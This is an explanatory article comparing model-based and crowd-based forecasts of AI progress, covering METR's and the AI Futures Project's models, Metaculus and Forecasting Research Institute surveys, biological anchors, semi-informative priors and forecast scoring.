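# When quantitative models and crowd judgment disagree about AI progress

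## What counts as a model forecast, and what counts as crowd judgment?

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents an eight-parameter model in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

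The milestones differ, so the eighteen years between the dates are only a rough measure of the disagreement. AGI usually means an AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. The Institute's definition is demanding. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI might well automate AI research some years before meeting that standard.

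The two dates also came from different methods. Kwa, whose organisation METR measures what AI systems can do, wrote equations for how labour, computing power and better algorithms feed into research, chose ranges for the parameters and ran the equations forward. The result is a model-based forecast, because its equations and parameters are stated and anyone can change an input and see how the output changes. The Institute pooled many people's own estimates, which makes its date crowd judgment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made nearly the same distinction in a review of ten forecasts, with numbers mostly from 2022, but it also counted the published views of single individuals as judgment.

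### Families of model and of crowd

Models differ in what they project. A compute-requirement model estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and when somebody could afford that much. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", bases its estimates on the human brain and evolution. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend without estimating what intelligence requires. One such trend is in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Economic growth models, such as Epoch's GATE, project how AI affects the wider economy and how those effects change AI progress in turn. Reference-class models start from how often comparable efforts succeed and use very little information about AI itself. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", for instance, treats AI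 research so far as a series of failed trials.

Crowds differ mainly in who gets to answer. On an open platform such as Metaculus, anyone may post a probability, and the site merges the answers. Its AGI question had drawn nearly 2,000 responses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The organiser of a selected panel picks its members, either for their knowledge of AI or because they are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Institute's panel has both, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. A researcher survey goes out to people who have published at leading AI conferences and relies on those who reply. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, 738 of 4,271 people replied. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens,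 and the price of a one-dollar contract serves as a probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry in a single year.

Effective compute, one of two quantities that recur in both the models and the questions organisers put to crowds, is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Kwa's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and at the start of 2026 algorithms are becoming five times as efficient each year. After a year at those rates, effective compute has grown about thirteenfold, so a developer can train what would have taken thirteen times the original computation with the original methods. The gain from algorithms is the difficult factor, because saying that an algorithm reaches some level of ability with less computation requires a way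 to measure ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose models later sections discuss, admits in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that treating training compute as the one number behind capability "seems increasingly fraught".

METR measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert three hours, regardless of how long the AI itself takes. Time horizon is easier to measure than most of the alternatives, but its implications are not obvious. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone knows which horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model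 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A full forecast assigns a probability to every year in which the milestone could arrive, and a single forecast year is a summary of those probabilities. Adding them up through a given year gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The median date is the year when this total reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%. The tails are the low-probability years at either end.

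The Institute's experts put the quartiles for AGI at 2039 and 2065, which implies a 50% chance that it arrives within that 26-year window. The median is 2050, eleven years after the first quartile and fifteen before the third, so the distribution is skewed toward later dates. Forecasts often have this shape, partly because the arrival date cannot be earlier than today but has no upper limit. In the AI Futures Project's model, the skew also arises because growth in computing power and the research workforce slows over time, so uncertainty about how much progress is still needed spreads over more years.

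Forecasts with similar medians can give very different probabilities for early dates. In Epoch's review, the 2022 researcher survey had a median of 2059, and a model of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain had a median of 2064. But the survey's probability of arrival by 2030 was 12%, while the emulation model's was 1%. (Epoch interpolated some of its figures from a fitted curve, so they are approximate.) For anyone deciding what to prepare for in the 2020s, that difference mattered far more than the five-year gap between the medians.

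People also misread forecast dates when they compare different statistics, such as a mode (the most likely year) and a median. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, is set in its lead author's most likely year, although his median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". When the *AI 2027* team later published new dates, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, as the team complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, and so counted the gap between the two statistics as part of the revision.

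The tails of a forecast distribution show how surprised the forecaster should be by an outcome. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the factor was 1.7, based on a METR report. They looked for the fault in their model and moved their forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The August median alone would not have shown whether this was a routine correction or a serious miss.

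A crowd's forecast has a second spread, because its members disagree with one another as well as being individually unsure. A typical member's quartiles show only individual uncertainty, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends plotting a band that holds the middle half of the respondents' individual curves. Differences in knowledge do not fully explain the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

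### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that could affect the outcome, including delays from policy, war or lack of demand, while a conditional forecast assumes that some stated condition holds. The Institute's date is conditional in one respect, because the panel gave a year assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. To remove the condition, multiply the probability that AGI arrives by a given year by 0.8.

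| By the end of | Chance of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Chance of AGI outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's unconditional probability passes 50% sometime in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines summaries of many people's answers, but the unconditional median is clearly later than the headline year of 2050.

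Modellers tend to impose a different condition. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now thinks a technical forecast is more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are. Kwa's forecast of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 is also conditional, assuming that progress doesn't stall and nobody deliberately slows it.

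A condition like this can explain much of a gap between forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of reaching some milestone by 2035 if nobody slows AI down. A reader who fully accepts the model may still think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and only a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2035 in that case. The reader's unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 55%, which is 15 points below the model's figure even though the reader doesn't dispute anything about the technology. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions for another reason, which is that an official can learn little from an unconditional forecast of 20% about whether a particular policy would change it.

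### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the mechanics of the case at hand, such as chips, algorithms and spending, while those who take the outside view reason from how often similar things have happened. This distinction is separate from the one between models and crowds, and models that take different views can produce very different forecasts. In Epoch's review, biological anchors, an inside-view model, had a median of 2052 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Semi-informative priors, an outside-view model, gave only a 20% chance of it by 2100.

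Forecasters using the inside view can account only for obstacles they have thought of. The outside view requires them to choose what to compare AI to, and the forecast is sensitive to that choice. For example, Davidson's result depends on when the trials begin and on whether a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work.

People in crowds also choose between inside and outside views, usually without saying so. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, moved its dates considerably earlier in its September 2022 update, and Epoch attributes much of the change to a move from outside-view to inside-view reasoning. Crowds sometimes forecast earlier dates than models do. Epoch's pooled median was 2045 for the judgment-based forecasts and 2089 for the models, whereas Kwa's model gave an earlier date than the Institute's panel. Epoch used a different pooling rule for each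 group, and warns that the result for the models depends heavily on the rule and the weights.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd calls his estimate "woefully off". Since o is 1, his score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. Someone who had said 60% would have scored 0.16. If AI had not solved such a problem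 by the deadline, the scores would have been about 0.005 for Todd and 0.36 for the other forecaster.

Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). That expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, so both exaggeration and false modesty make it worse. Unlikely things happen, so a score on one question is weak evidence of skill, and forecasters are compared by their averages over many questions.

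A forecast for a date such as 2050 can't be scored yet because the outcome, o, is unknown. Even then, scoring a forecaster's median date won't reveal much, since a 50% probability scores 0.25 whatever happens. Probabilities well away from 50% give more informative scores, and the ones that can be scored soon are in the early tail. For example, a forecast of 30% by 2030 can be scored by the end of 2030. Evidence also accumulates unevenly, because the arrival of AGI would settle every question about later years at once, while each year without it settles only the questions about that year. If governments slow AI down, forecasts that assumed they wouldn't can't be scored.

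Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Testing models on past data is not an easy substitute. Kwa thinks his model probably can't be tested this way, because it is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

### Where the line blurs

Models contain a good deal of judgment. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". He took them from other models and from asking around, and spent about fifteen hours on the exercise. At the AI Futures Project, each forecaster picks parameters, weights three ways of setting the model's key threshold, and then adjusts the result. The group's August update forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. With Brendan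 Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030. Halstead thought this too confident and published 60%. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admits they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already held.

Crowd forecasters also read the models, and Epoch expects judgment-based forecasts to use them as one input among many. Epoch's review lists Cotra's biological anchors among the models and her personal update two years later, with a median of 2040, among the judgments, although she derived the update from the same model with revised inputs. Surveys also involve some modelling, since an analyst has to fit a curve to the few points that each respondent supplies. Some of the forecasters in a crowd are now AI agents. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five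 of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

The definitions still classify most cases if we apply them to the published number rather than to its author. The 70% from Halstead's parameters is a model-based forecast because anyone can load those parameters and reproduce it. The 60% is one person's judgment about a model, and no equation derives it from the 70%.

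## How far apart are they on the same milestone?

The newest median dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to 2050, but they refer to different events. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and colleagues now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Roughly, a company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On Metaculus, people forecast when a developer will announce a "weakly general" AI system and then a "general" one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest dates.

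| Source | Forecast made | Milestone | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | As fast as is technically feasible |
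| METR (Kwa's model) | February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research and development automated | 2032 | Progress doesn't stall and nobody slows it |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | General AI | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as recognised by most of the panel | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
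| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as recognised by most of the panel | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

AI Futures chose its dates by judgment, informed by several models. In the runs of its main model where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May moved the median later. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

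The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about other subjects in the next two waves, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, so its spring forecasts of AGI are about half a year older than the newest AI Futures dates.

### What each milestone requires

The Automated Coder is the narrowest of these milestones, since it covers only software engineering, while Kwa's milestone covers all of AI research and development. The two also set different thresholds. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures author, guesses in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a company will have an Automated Coder when AI makes its coding about 20 times as fast. In Kwa's model, automating a fraction f of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so a 20-fold speedup means 95% automation and a 100-fold speedup means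 99%.

In the model, going from 95% to 99% takes about a third of the doublings of effective compute between early 2026 and the 99% mark. If those doublings come at a steady pace, the model passes 95% in about 2030. So about two of the five years between Kokotajlo's August date and Kwa's come from the choice of milestone. This estimate is rough because coding is only part of research, and AI may automate the other parts later. Kwa's assumptions are also deliberately conservative, which explains some of the remaining three years.

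TED-AI and the Institute's AGI are the closest match between a modelling group's milestone and a panel's, because both cover nearly all cognitive work. TED-AI requires the skill of top experts, a higher standard than the Institute's 90th-percentile professional. The Institute's definition is stricter in other ways. Its requirements on sale and cost exclude any system that a company keeps for its own research, and more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists. Panellists are therefore forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and those opinions could lag behind the technology by years.

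It isn't certain which standard the panellists had in mind. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute says the question is about the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard requires more skill and has no cost limit.

Metaculus' general-AI question is the only one in the table with a physical test. The criteria, according to a copy on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, include a robot assembling a model car and an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person. A single system must also score highly on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming problems. A system that passed all of this might still not act independently enough to replace human workers, according to a summary on the same site. The question is therefore stricter than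 the Institute's about manual skill but much looser about the ability to do a job. The weakly general question has simpler tests and doesn't involve a robot.

The forecast for general AI may be later because of the robotics requirement. Metaculus also asks how long it will take to go from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it makes sense for superintelligence to come before general AI if many forecasters expect AI to master intellectual work before it can assemble a model car.

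Some published dates aren't medians. In the *Defense One* article *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That date is the early end of a range, so it can't be compared with the medians in the table.

### What the conditions change

If AGI arrives before 2100, the Institute's experts give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. They give that condition an 80% chance, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 forecasts puts this unconditional median in 2057, though the true date is probably a little earlier because the forecast gives later years less probability. The superforecasters' unconditional chance is 40% by 2047.

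Multiplying one panel median by another can give a different answer from the median of the panellists' combined forecasts. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 10%. Multiplying each panellist's two answers gives overall chances of 90%, 40% and 2% for AGI by 2050. The median is 40%, which equals the product of the two medians. If the first and third panellists swap their second answers, the overall chances become 10%, 40% and 18%. The median falls to 18%, but the product of the two medians is still 40%.

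The first pattern is more plausible, since people who are sure that AGI is coming probably also expect it sooner. So 40% by 2050 is probably close, though only the individual answers could confirm it. The remaining 20% includes both futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century and futures in which it exists but most of the panel denies it.

The AI Futures dates also need correcting because they assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Expected slowdowns could explain the whole gap only if they were very likely. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, the middle of the authors' range, and any slowdown would delay it beyond 2039. The chance of a slowdown would then have to be 60% to match the roughly 20% chance that the Institute's experts give AGI by the end of 2039. It would have to be higher still if we also counted the cases in which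 TED-AI would arrive between 2028 and 2039 without a slowdown. Metaculus forecasters also have to allow for slowdowns, and they still give general AI a 75% chance by October 2036.

When the forecasts were made also matters. Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035 at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, which puts Lifland's at roughly mid-2033. The Institute's experts answered 2050 that spring, about sixteen years later than his date. The gap has since grown to more than twenty years, but the experts answered before METR published the report that led the AI Futures authors to revise their dates in November. Some of the growth may disappear when the Institute asks again.

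It is hard to say how much of the sixteen years comes from the definitions. The requirements for sale, cost and agreement could plausibly account for several years, but removing the Institute's condition adds about seven.

The definitions match exactly on one milestone, an AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours. When the Institute asked experts for a date, the median answer was 2030. METR had already measured a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would take it past eight hours by late 2026. The experts' date is more than three years later, and differing definitions can't explain the gap.

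### Disagreement within each camp

The two crowds' forecasts are about as far from each other as the panel's is from the models'. Metaculus' median date for general AI is two years earlier than Kwa's date and about 27 years earlier than the unconditional median of the Institute's experts. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036 and doesn't overlap with the Institute's, which runs from 2039 to 2065 even when AGI is assumed to arrive this century.

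Metaculus' forecast needs almost no correction for the possibility that AGI never arrives, because the crowd put only 1.7% of its probability after 2199 in an early-2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). So Metaculus forecasters give their version of general AI an even chance by late 2030, while the Institute's experts give theirs about one chance in five by 2039. The different tests explain some of this gap, since a system could pass Metaculus' test without outperforming professionals in every office job, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

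Expertise doesn't explain the gap either, at least within the Institute's panel. Superforecasters and AI experts gave dates for AGI that were three years apart, and both groups put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at 80%.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. In the 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. The same survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so it's hard to see how both forecasts could be right. The two dates are 69 years apart, more than twice the gap between Metaculus and the Institute's panel.

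Modellers disagree too, even when they share a model. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, and their 90% dates were much further apart. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland thus left a 10% chance that AI companies would still need human programmers 44 years from now, even if those companies went as fast as they could.

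The authors treated the model's output differently. Kokotajlo adopted it almost unchanged but with somewhat less uncertainty, because three ways of setting the model's key threshold had given nearly the same answer. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that the two men's forecasts had not converged as the predicted dates drew nearer, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". By November both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although the authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%.

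### How the dates have moved since 2020

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model had a median of 2052 for transformative AI. It continued a line of work on brain-sized computation that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI, a much lower bar, in about 2051, so the crowd was in effect more cautious than the model.

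The crowd's forecast then moved faster. By July 2023, Metaculus' date for weakly general AI had moved up by about 25 years, to January 2026, according to The Decoder. Cotra's median had moved to 2040 in 2022. The forecast from the survey of AI researchers moved less, from about 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023.

Since then the Metaculus date for weakly general AI has slipped. In mid-2023 it was two and a half years away, and three years later it was still fourteen months away. Forecasters were right that the milestone was much closer than they had thought in 2020, but in 2023 they expected it too soon.

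The date for general AI has moved in both directions. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 by the end of October 2025, the latter according to the page of a companion question that Anthony (2020) posted. Copies on the Longterm Wiki show April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. By mid-2026 it was November 2030, close to the early 2025 date.

Lifland's forecasts followed a similar path. His median for TED-AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then moved earlier in 2026. In its April update, the AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to coding agents improving faster than it had expected. It had previously thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo's median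 for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August, while Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

The Metaculus and AI Futures forecasts have moved roughly together, perhaps because both groups react to the same news. Metaculus forecasters may also read the AI Futures posts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

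The Institute's panel has moved much less. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, it asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all these panellists, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

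## How does a compute or trend model produce a date?

In most models of AI progress, the modeller picks a quantity that stands for progress, projects its path, and estimates the level it must reach for the milestone to arrive. The forecast date is when the path reaches that level. Since both the path and the level are uncertain, the modeller usually gives each uncertain number a range, has a computer draw values from those ranges many times, and counts how often the path reaches the level by a given year.

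The level is hard to set because nobody has yet built the AI in question. Cotra derived it from biology. The AI Futures Project derives it from trends in what AI can do, and Kwa derives it from how much research AI already automates. Davidson did not use a level.

### Computation needed and computation affordable

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared the computation needed to train transformative AI, using the algorithms of 2020, with what a developer could afford. Her central estimate was that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Judging by how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed, she allowed ten times as much for an AI. She then estimated the cost of training it:

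Training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Cotra estimated P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, which she estimated by extrapolating from smaller networks. H, the effective horizon, is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience go into each data point.

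Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. An AI that answers customer-service calls could learn from very short stretches, because a sensible reply mostly depends on what the caller has just said. But transforming the economy might take abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, and an AI might need similarly long stretches to learn them. Since H multiplies everything else, going from one second to one year raises the compute required by a factor of 32 million. Her median estimates ran from 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*.

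Three of Cotra's six anchors correspond to short, medium and long horizons. The other three are based on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the computation evolution performed to produce the brain, and the size of the human genome. Epoch AI notes that the estimates range from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgment and reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six were too low.

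Spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms make up the other side of the comparison. In her spending path, as described in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the cost doubles every two years until 2040, which would bring it to about $180 billion. Growth then slows until spending reaches a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows 3% a year.

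Suppose that a dollar also buys twice as much computation every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the requirement just as often. Together with Cotra's spending path, these trends close 1.3 doublings of the gap each year, so a requirement ten times as large delays the date by about 2.6 years, or about four years once spending reaches its cap. Requirements of 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations therefore give dates 18 to 28 years apart. Because growth is exponential and fast, even an enormous range of possible requirements spreads the dates over only a few decades, which is how Cotra could get a usable median of 2052.

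The median still depends heavily on the weights and the growth rates. Others can substitute their own values, as Hadshar did with answers from a forecasting tournament. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but defends it as a way to put limits on the date, which is a more modest use than most readers made of the 2052 figure.

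### A chance of success each year

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately ignored how AI works. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year.

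He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record when we know nothing else about it. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year as a try gives 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 20%.

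The trouble is that the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their very first year. Davidson therefore let the user choose the first-year chance, 1/X. In the simplest version of his framework, the formula becomes:

Chance of success within the next k years = k / (X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. With Davidson's central value of 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%, and with 100 it is 9%. He chose these values from reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. The first-year chance affects the answer more than any other input and is the hardest to estimate.

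Under this formula, a long record of failure lowers the yearly chance of AGI only slightly. With X at 300, 64 years of failure reduce it from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is extremely unlikely must therefore have a reason other than the field's record so far. However, if a try is always one calendar year, the cumulative chance wouldn't reach 50% until the 2380s.

Davidson got higher probabilities when he counted tries by effort instead of by calendar year. He defined a try as a given percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computation behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so he expected many more tries by 2036 than when he counted calendar years. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computation. His overall figure gives the three definitions equal weight and assumes an initial 10% chance that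 AGI is impossible, which results in 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He set these weights by intuition, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

So this design doesn't produce a median date this century. It also doesn't account for anything AI has learned to do, because an AI that writes most of a company's code and one that can barely finish a sentence both count as failures to build AGI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and anybody who quotes his 8% today without updating it leaves out most of what we know.

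### Three ways to set the level for an Automated Coder

Cotra used biological comparisons because the AI systems of 2020 gave little direct evidence of how much compute advanced AI would require. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Model, argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence of the effective compute required. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, and it must estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

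The original version used only METR's time horizon. It fitted the horizon's growth against effective compute, extended the trend, and found where the trend reached the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. This required horizon is largely a guess. Lifland put it at 125 years of work in December 2025, and Kokotajlo settled on one year the following April. The two figures are seven doublings apart, which is more than two and a half years of calendar time at 4.5 months per doubling.

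In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives. The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecaster enters the current uplift and its growth rate. Part of the model then calculates how capable AI must be before a company would prefer AIs alone to humans alone.

The second alternative uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reached the milestone. Readers objected in the comments that a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works unaided, and that competition could hold revenue down while capability rose sharply. The group accepts that revenue depends on other things too. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters' median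 estimates of current growth are only five- to sevenfold a year.

Uplift gets the most weight of the three methods in the combined forecasts, and about half in Kokotajlo's, according to output that a reader quoted.

The model also has to project effective compute, which depends partly on AI itself. Better AI coders let researchers run experiments faster. The experiments improve the algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute, so the next AI automates more of the coding. This loop is limited because new ideas get harder to find and because experiments need chips, which extra coders don't supply. After the Automated Coder arrives, the main driver is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the December version with Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last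 in 38% of simulations. With his median values, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

### The uplift forecast by hand

The same update includes a stripped-down model that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the model tracks the gain above that, uplift minus 1, and assumes that it grows exponentially. The time to an Automated Coder is then:

Months = D × log₂((U_needed − 1) / (U_now − 1))

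D is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months per doubling. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is about 21 months, or May 2028 if we count from August 2026. According to the quoted output, the full model with the uplift method gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027. That date is earlier mainly because the doublings get shorter as AI approaches full automation.

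| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Months per doubling | Doublings | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 15 |

Each present uplift in the table has some evidence behind it. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long the contributions to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. By their estimates, on 8% of the days a core contributor worked in the second quarter of 2026, that person's output would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on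 the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

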